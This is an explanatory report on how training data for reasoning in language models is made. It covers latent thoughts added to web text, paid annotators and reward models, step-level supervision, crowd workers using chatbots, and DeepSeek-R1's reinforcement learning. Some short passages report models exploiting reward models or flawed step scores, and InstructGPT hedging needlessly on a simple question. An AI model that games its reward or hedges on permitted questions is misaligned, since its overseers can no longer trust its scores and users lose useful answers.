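Averaged over all tokens, the thoughts barely improved the model's predictions, but they helped most at difficult points, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference when predicting most online text. Writing thoughts after every token is also very slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a follow-up method that trains the model in stages to do without them.

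*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed end product of a much longer thought process. In their main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, a few sentences at a time, and had it write the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead to each passage. They then trained a small model, weaker than GPT-4o-mini and with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages and the thoughts together.

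They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of training, 8 billion tokens in all. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| What the small model trained on | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout, with no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages that GPT-4o-mini had rephrased | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Rephrased pages with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
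| Original pages with thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The added thoughts helped the small model more than 7.5 billion tokens of new mathematical text did. Having the same strong model, GPT-4o-mini, rephrase the text helped much less, so the benefit did not come just from its wording. But GPT-4o-mini knows far more mathematics than the small model, and some of that knowledge must have passed into the thoughts. The experiment is therefore partly distillation and cannot show how much of the added reasoning was implicit in the pages.

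A second experiment reduces this problem. The team first trained the small model on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, and the model then generated its own thoughts for a separate 1.92 billion tokens. For each passage, it generated four candidates and picked one at random, weighted toward thoughts that were simple and made the passage easier to predict. The team trained a new copy of the model on the result, used that copy to generate better thoughts, and repeated the cycle.

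The model's MATH scores rose for three rounds and stayed above those of models trained on the plain text for just as long. A model can therefore learn more from a text by reasoning about it, with only a little outside help at the start. However, Ruan and colleagues tested this only on a small model and mostly on mathematics. The model's GSM8K scores also fell over the rounds unless it had extra training for that test, possibly because training on so much mathematical text had made it worse at handling ordinary language.

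In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried a simpler method on a larger scale. They asked a model to simulate an expert's thinking about each document and added the result to the end of the document. Then they trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain documents and one on documents with thoughts. The model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K, against 19.2% for the other, and 21.8% against 9.1% on MATH. It was trained on only about a third as many documents, since thoughts took up the rest of its 100 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that the method makes pre-training three times as data-efficient.

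The thoughts came from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so here too, part of the gain may be knowledge that the documents never contained, even implicitly. The plain model was also very weak. It scored 26.2% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, which is barely better than guessing.

The team also trained existing models further in this way and compared them with models that had only the same final fine-tuning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 18.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition with the extra training and 5.8% without it. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 57.5% and 50.5%. Wang and colleagues think Llama gained more because its original training text contained less reasoning. If they are right, the size of the gap depends on which published text a lab has already used.

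The tests on mathematics may overstate how much thoughts add to text in general. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of general web text. Another model had divided each page at 32 places and written reasoning that led from each part to the next. Adding this reasoning helped as much as having 1.8 times as many real tokens.

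But varied repetition and longer documents can explain most of that benefit, leaving a fairly small part for the missing reasoning. When the same helper model rephrased each page 32 times and the team joined the versions into one long document, the result was as useful as 1.64 times as many real tokens. Kim and colleagues also worry about distillation, although their further tests suggest it is not the whole explanation.

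At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) have since combined the two approaches in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They use a strong model to insert reasoning into pretraining text, then use reinforcement learning with a judge model to make the trained model's own thoughts more useful.

In all these experiments, the added thoughts differ from the reasoning that the Olympiad example suggests is missing from published text. Ruan and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's thoughts typically supply background and derivations in a consistent, clean form. They fill in skipped steps but contain few false starts. A model has to be prompted to include false starts. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) gives a prompt that requests doubts and corrections and warns against textbook-style explanation.

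### The reasoning that is already on the web

The best evidence that published text teaches reasoning comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave factual questions and simple mathematical problems to two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and looked for the pretraining documents that had most influenced each answer.

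The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That would take far too much computation, so the researchers used a mathematical approximation that estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if training had given a document slightly more weight. They ranked 5 million documents this way for each question.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these problems showed how to do the calculation, often with different numbers.

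One task was to find the slope of a line through two points. The formula is (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), so a line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 6 / 2 = 3. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that gives this method in code or mathematics. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. The models had evidently learned a procedure they could apply to new numbers.

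Pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, appeared in the top ranks ten times as often as expected by chance, and other sources of code about twice as often. People on these forums explain how to do things, so the pages contain much of the reasoning that finished work omits.

This agrees with Xiang and colleagues more than it contradicts them, because they think textbooks do show the real process for problems like arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Ruis and colleagues did not test problems that require a search or problems from other fields. They also examined only a small sample of the pretraining text, so rarer documents might have mattered more, though they think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant.

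Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues come closest to measuring how much reasoning is missing from published text on harder mathematics, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They used a model to search 200,000 mathematical web documents for habits of good problem solvers, including checking a result and backtracking (giving up on an approach that isn't working). Both habits were infrequent, even though the documents had been chosen for their mathematics.

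They then tested whether this scarcity matters. They selected two sets of pages from the same kind of web text, one that showed these habits and one that showed almost none. A model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, preserving the habits in the first set and adding none to the second. Each rewritten set contained 8.3 million tokens. After training on the first set, a small Llama model matched a similar Qwen model at learning a number puzzle through reinforcement learning. The Llama model improved little when it was trained on the second set instead.

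The useful pages were already on the web, but they were too thinly spread for the model to learn the habits. The team could fix this by finding and concentrating them. At the rate assumed earlier for expert writing, $50 per 1,000 tokens, 8.3 million tokens would cost $415,000. That is a small sum for a leading lab, but filtering existing pages costs less.

In a related test, Gandhi and colleagues trained the Llama model on worked puzzles that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. The model later improved as much as it did when trained on correct solutions. But a program can check the answers to these puzzles afterwards. In medicine, where nothing would automatically correct a wrong dose, the result is no reason to accept mistaken reasoning.

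### How large the gap is, by field

Nobody has measured how much human reasoning is missing from published text, and unwritten thoughts leave nothing to count. The experiments instead measure how much more useful a text is for training once a model has added thoughts to it. The estimated gain is about threefold for the mathematical and educational text that Wang and colleagues used, and 1.8-fold for general web pages. If labs' use of text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, those gains would cover about 15 months and 8 months of growth, respectively. Both gains are upper limits on what the missing reasoning contributes, because they include gains from distilled knowledge and, for web pages, from repetition.

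Published text leaves out little of the reasoning behind routine calculation and school mathematics, where explanations are plentiful. It leaves out much more for competition problems and probably for research mathematics, since published proofs rarely include the search that led to them. Physics may be similar. When Wang and colleagues had a model write thoughts about 20,000 documents from many fields, its thoughts on mathematics and physics were notably long. But the length of a model's thoughts is only a rough guide to what a human author left out.

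It is harder to judge how much reasoning is missing from published text about programming. Public code shows the procedure itself, and forums contain many explanations of why something failed. AfterQuery emphasizes the hours an engineer spends on wrong explanations for a bug. Those may well be missing, but these studies did not measure how often. For everyday writing, Zelikman and colleagues' results suggest there is little useful reasoning to restore.

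For medicine and law, the claim rests on plausible examples, since none of the experiments tested whether adding the reasoning behind diagnoses or contracts improves a model's work in those fields. Specialist text also does not necessarily leave more out. In the same sample of documents, the model wrote shorter thoughts about texts for experts than about texts for undergraduates. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) suggests that models learn reasoning skills more easily in mathematics because pretraining has already exposed them to so many examples. If so, fields with fewer public examples could gain more from new ones, but none of these experiments compared experts' thoughts with a model's.

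## Paying people to write, rank and check answers, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 even the largest language models often failed at school word problems, so their output was poor training data for other models. Researchers instead paid people to supply the reasoning and judgment the models lacked. Most of these people were generalists hired through freelance sites and data vendors, and some of the best-known experiments on human training data used their work.

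### Worked solutions and the first verifiers

GSM8K, the set of school math problems used as a test in many of the experiments on added thoughts, came from one of these purchases. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI collected 8,500 problems with solutions in everyday language and kept about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

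Freelancers on the website Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and the data vendor Surge AI then found workers to write the rest. The workers had to explain their solutions as fully as possible and avoid reusing the same settings. OpenAI gave them draft questions from its model GPT-3, which they could use, change or ignore, so some of the problems may have begun as GPT-3 drafts. Other workers then solved every problem again, and OpenAI fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second check of a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

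A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on full solutions with written steps, but only 5.2% after training to give the final answer directly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, however, that a model trained only to imitate full solutions would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems. To reach 80%, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have needed at least 100 times as many training problems, or about 750,000.

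Their alternative was to train a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions:

1. Train a model briefly on the workers' solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the worker's.
3. Train the verifier to predict these marks from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, generate 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier rates highest.

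The second step turns about 7,500 human solutions into 750,000 marked examples without any more human work.

In one test problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kg of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kg. Together they need (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kg a week. When the 6-billion-parameter model answered once, it left out the number of German Shepherds, got the bulldogs' portions wrong and arrived at 49. But the verifier picked a correct solution from the model's hundred attempts. Over the whole test, the small model with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger.

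Verifiers didn't help when there were few training problems. Generating more than 400 candidate solutions made the results worse, because a wider search also found more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Because the marks depended only on the final answer, a solution with faulty reasoning could count as correct.

Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a large set of similar problems, with solutions in program code. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters to imitate these solutions raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier trained on the human-written set took the system above 80%. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that reaching 80% would take a model more than 7 million times that size. Developers now test their best models on competition problems that are far harder than GSM8K.

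### Forty contractors and a reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no final answer that a program could check. OpenAI's next large purchase of human work dealt with such requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups, but it did not require expertise in any subject.

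The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to about 13,000 requests. Many requests came from customers trying out earlier models, and the contractors made up others. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

Next, the contractors ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 requests, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples instead of a general pattern. Keeping all the comparisons from one request together solved the problem.

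The reward model reads a request x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which a person preferred the answer y_w to the answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. Training maximizes the probability of the person's actual choice, averaged over all the pairs.

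The paediatrician prefers the calm reply to the father of the feverish boy, but the reward model might at first score it 0.5 and the longer, alarming reply 1.5. The difference is −1, so the predicted probability of her choice is σ(−1) = 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training raises the calm reply's score and lowers the alarming one's. If they reach 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training adjusts each score in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which has fallen from 0.73 to 0.12. The pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore affect it most.

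Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 100 to both would leave the loss unchanged. If three in four doctors preferred the calm reply, the loss over all their choices would be lowest when that reply scored ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other. If every doctor preferred it, even slightly, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. The scores thus reflect how often people choose an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

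The last stage, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further requests, used the reward model's scores and needed no new human judgments. The team subtracted from each score the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, β × ln(p_new / p_old). p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_old is the probability from the starting model, which had only imitated demonstrations, and β sets the penalty's strength. For example, an answer that has become 20 times as likely has about 3β subtracted from its score.

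OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

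The small model had become better at doing what customers asked, which is what people rated it on, but it still had less knowledge than the large one. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' requests than the model fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 requests. The public tasks were mostly ones that a program could score easily, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' requests asked for writing or ideas. The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

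InstructGPT also picked up weaknesses from the contractors and their instructions. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could predict the result accurately. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and only one person judged most pairs. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. A separate group, whose judgments were not used in training, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, so the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 people, though both groups came from the same vendors.

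This three-stage procedure became standard, but as Olmo 3's preference pairs show, the judgments no longer have to come from people.

### Scoring each step

Ranking an answer or checking its final result gives one verdict on the whole answer. Suppose a model works out the boy's dose as 12 × 15 = 160 and then 160 / 24 = 7.5. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so a check of the final result accepts the solution. In another attempt, the model writes 12 × 15 = 180 and then 180 / 24 = 8.5. The check rejects this solution without showing that the first step was right. Someone who marks each step would catch the first error in both attempts. Researchers call checking the final result outcome supervision and marking each step process supervision.

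*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. In the simplest version, a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, while one that imitated human solutions got 22.3% wrong. The human-written steps therefore made almost no difference for a user who needs only the final answer.

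The results were different when people read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The best model trained directly on final answers, with only a handful of human solutions to start from, had a faulty step in 12.4% of them, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps. The estimates are noisy because the readers often disagreed, but a gap of this kind matters for a tutor, or for a doctor checking the reasoning behind a dose.

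Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that they could get much of this benefit without paying for step labels. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, but its predictions matched people's verdicts on the steps more closely than they matched the answer labels it had learned from. Reinforcement learning with this reward model cut the share of right answers that contained a faulty step to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

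OpenAI tested step labels on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), workers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, which kept the labelling cost similar to that of judging a whole solution without an answer key. The training data, PRM800K, contain about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

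To make each label more useful, the researchers mostly showed workers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their latest step-scoring model had rated highly. Each of these solutions contained at least one error that the model had missed. Before joining the main phase, workers had to label 30 trial solutions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Hidden test questions then let the researchers remove workers whose work got worse.

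The trained step-scoring model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Three steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Longer solutions also tend to score lower, since even ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60.

For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions. The team then compared three ways of choosing one, and did the same with 100 solutions each for 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams. Lightman and colleagues (2024) give these results in the conference version:

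| How the system chose a solution | MATH problems solved | Newer exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on step labels | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On the MATH problems, the step labels led to 29 more correct solutions out of 500 than final-answer labels. But the 78.2% score came from a system that picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, and the GPT-4 model that wrote those attempts was not trained on the step labels. The test also had only 500 problems, because Lightman and colleagues had moved the other 4,500 from the standard MATH test into their training data.

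The comparison wasn't quite fair either, because the two scoring models had learned from different solutions. The final-answer model had over ten times as many, since a program can label those for free, while the step-scoring model had carefully chosen difficult ones. So the team ran a smaller experiment that applied both kinds of label to the same solutions. Labelling by hand would have cost too much, so they used the large step-scoring model in place of the workers. Training on step labels still gave better results at every dataset size. Each label was about 2.6 times as effective when the team chose convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones.

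DeepMind's near-tie on final answers is consistent with this. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and in OpenAI's experiment too, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels. Step labels did better only as their number grew. That makes process supervision expensive, particularly in fields where only experts can label the steps.

Researchers soon found ways to produce the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common one. A model finishes the same partial solution many times, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the score of the partial solution's last step. If eight out of ten attempts succeed after step 2 but only one in ten after step 3, step 3 is probably wrong. This method needs a known final answer, but nobody has to read the steps. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*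 (2026), other researchers now train step-scoring models with formal verification tools, which check a step by strict logical rules.

Step-scoring models were also less dependable than the OpenAI results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models simply asked to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring without reasoning any better. From 2024, labs had great success in mathematics and programming by rewarding final answers alone.

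Researchers still use step labels in fields where answers are harder to check. *BioPRM* (2026) applies them to laboratory protocols in biology and cites similar work in science and medicine. An error in the third step of a protocol may not show until the experiment fails, and finding it takes someone who knows the procedure.

### A thousand good examples

In the same month as PRM800K, a team led by researchers at Meta published evidence that a very small dataset could be enough for fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without rankings or reinforcement learning.

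Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 requests with other models' replies. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better 65% of the time against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples that other researchers had generated largely by machine.

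To find out why so few examples sufficed, the team trained a smaller model on different selections of forum answers and had ChatGPT grade the model's output from 1 to 6. Filtering the forum answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Varied questions from the Stack Exchange forums worked better than how-to articles from wikiHow, which are well written but similar in form. Training on up to 16 times as many answers of the same quality brought no improvement.

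Zhou and colleagues argue that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. A small follow-up supports them. LIMA had not been trained on conversations with several turns, and it often lost track of them. After the team added 30 sample conversations to its training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, though so few examples were unlikely to have taught it new facts.

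LIMA is often good evidence for quality over quantity, but weak evidence for buying data from experts. Of its 1,000 training examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 50 came from an existing research dataset, and the researchers wrote the other 200. Forum users had written most of the training set for free, and their votes determined much of the selection. The researchers' 200 answers come to about 67,000 tokens, which would cost about $3,300 at the assumed rate of $50 per 1,000 tokens.

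The test was also fairly easy. It consisted largely of everyday requests, such as advice and creative writing, and the crowd workers who judged the replies may have been unable to spot subtle errors. When the researchers examined 50 replies themselves, they rated half excellent and found that six failed to follow the request. They say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that writing such examples takes mental effort that is hard to scale up.

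Developers did not settle on a thousand examples, and Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used over 2,000 times as many. Its developers wanted the model to work through difficult mathematics and code, which takes more than a suitable style. LIMA's result may well apply to the style of an answer but not to the ability to solve hard problems.

### From general workers to specialists

Votes on a forum help sort good answers from bad ones when enough readers can tell the difference. Crowd work has long relied on the same idea. In 2008, researchers found that the combined judgments of several non-experts could match an expert's on language tasks, and many datasets followed (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*).

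Combining judgments works only if each person is right more often than not. Suppose five people independently decide which of two answers is better. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a plausible wrong answer misleads most people, so that each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, and hiring more of the same workers lowers that figure further.

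The early projects showed signs of this limit. Anyone who had done well at school could check a GSM8K problem, but some InstructGPT requests needed expertise that the contractors lacked. OpenAI generally told them to skip those requests, so the hardest questions tended to get no human judgment. For PRM800K, it gave workers the correct final answers, partly to clear up their misunderstandings of the problems.

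GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how much specialists can outperform other capable people. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered about 34% correctly, even though they could search the web. Guessing would give 25%.

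Assuming people either know an answer or guess at random, someone who scores 34% knows about 12% of the answers, and someone who scores 65% knows about 53%. Even with web access, educated outsiders could not substitute for specialists. But the experts were often wrong too, so a lab that hires one chemist to write an answer key for such questions should expect mistakes in it.

GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, but a labeller often only has to judge an answer a model has written. Judging is usually easier, and Cobbe and colleagues designed their verifiers on that assumption. A non-expert may follow a clear argument to the right conclusion, or may be misled by a fluent wrong one. The 34% score shows that non-experts could rarely find the answers on their own, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge a model's answers.

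Specialists who could judge GPQA's questions were scarce, and their lead over models did not last. In September 2024, within a year of the test's publication, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 had scored higher on a selected part of it than the experts with doctorates it had recruited for comparison.

A second reason to doubt general crowd work is that workers may use a model to do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, $1 for each summary of a medical paper's abstract. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and trained a detector on older human summaries and on ones that ChatGPT had written for the same task. They estimate that workers used a language model for 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%). The detector classified all five summaries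 that workers had typed entirely by hand as human, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for a model's.

That was a small sample and a task that ChatGPT does easily. Later evidence shows that the share depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on the platform Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not rule out AI use. On Prolific, the researchers found no AI use among the people they had asked to avoid it. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. They could not be certain who had used a model, and relied on signs such as pasted text.

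Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among the most experienced, the share was 60%, which suggests that others had missed some cases. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Researchers cannot yet detect such answers reliably, and some teams have turned to experts or done the evaluations themselves.

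When a worker submits a model-written answer without disclosing it, the lab pays for a person's reasoning but receives a model's output, which it could have got directly from the model for less money. Training on that output is a form of distillation, and if the model is weak, its mistakes enter the training data labeled as human work.

These findings give labs good reasons to hire specialists, but they do not show how much each reason influenced labs' decisions. Specialists' greater knowledge is their only clear advantage. A doctor who earns $200 an hour can use a chatbot as easily as a crowd worker can, and none of these studies measured how often specialists do. Xu and Malkin found that records of copying and pasting identified AI use fairly reliably, so a vendor could ask its experts to write in an editor that keeps such records. This would not catch someone who reads a model's answer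 on another screen and types it out.

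## Models that learn to reason from checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

A specialist's written reasoning is worth paying for only if a model can't find equally good reasoning by itself. In mathematics and programming, a model often can if it gets feedback on which of its answers are right.

### From STaR to o1

An early version of the idea appeared in *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman, who later worked on Quiet-STaR, and three co-authors. The method runs in a loop:

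1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve many problems step by step.
2. For each problem it gets wrong, give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
3. Fine-tune the model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
4. Start again with the improved model.

People supply the answers and a handful of examples, and the model writes everything else. But the model must do better than chance at the start. GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, was too weak to start improving this way, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the feverish boy may have another dose now, are also a problem. A model that guesses is right half the time, and its worthless explanations for those correct guesses then enter the training data.

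In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the method, and other researchers spent months trying to reproduce it. A common test was the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 44.6% for the preview and 74.4% for the finished o1 on the 30 problems from 2024.

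### Reasoning without human examples

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its method for training a model to reason in *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in *Nature* that September after peer review. The researchers started with a base model of 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that imitating people would limit the model, partly because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. Data vendors also complain about these omissions, but DeepSeek let the model learn the missing steps itself.

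The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write its reasoning in a marked section and then give an answer. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format. A program checked math answers against a key and ran code against tests. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided reward models at this stage because they had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

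Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to about 23. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, which was higher than the average human contestant's.

The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

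The computing cost about $202,000, not counting the base model. At the $200 an hour that AfterQuery reports for physicians, that would buy about 1,000 hours of a physician's time.

People still contributed a great deal, though they did not write reasoning traces for this model. The training questions included 26,000 mathematical problems from exams and competitions, 25,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. People had written most of these for other purposes. The base model had also been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web, including many reasoning traces. DeepSeek's researchers say this training enabled it to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

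R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace, and it gave only a bare answer after the reasoning. Training on checkable problems had also done little to improve its writing or its ability to follow detailed instructions.

### What people did for the "cold start"

DeepSeek fixed these faults in a second model, R1. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand reasoning traces, which they called cold-start data. Their motive was mainly commercial, since users like reasoning that reads as if a person were thinking aloud. They did not hire mathematicians to write it:

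1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand questions.
2. Programs discarded wrong answers, repetitive text and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model followed these examples to rewrite many more.
5. People checked the results.

The annotators checked and edited reasoning that a model had produced. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage of training. The instruction test measures how often replies meet precise requirements, and the chat score measures how often a judge model picks the reply over a competitor's.

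| Stage | AIME 2024 | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Base model after the cold-start data | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Training on the tidied traces produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored almost 19 points lower on the AIME. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of those points. The finished R1 scored 71.5% on the hardest part of GPQA, still below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

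About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems that an intermediate version of R1 had solved, and the researchers kept only correct solutions. The whole set contains 4.3 billion tokens. At the assumed rate of $50 per 1,000 tokens, experts would have charged about $215 million to write that much. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing to produce it, plus the wages of the annotators who checked some of the answers.

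### How a group of attempts teaches the model

DeepSeek's training method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A right answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are right. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38.

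Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of some text under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The method maximizes the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, once an update has made a good answer 20% more likely, there is nothing to gain by raising it further, so one lucky answer can't pull the model far off course. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1, with ε at 10, because a tight one stopped the model from learning from many tokens. The drift term is a penalty like InstructGPT's for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps.

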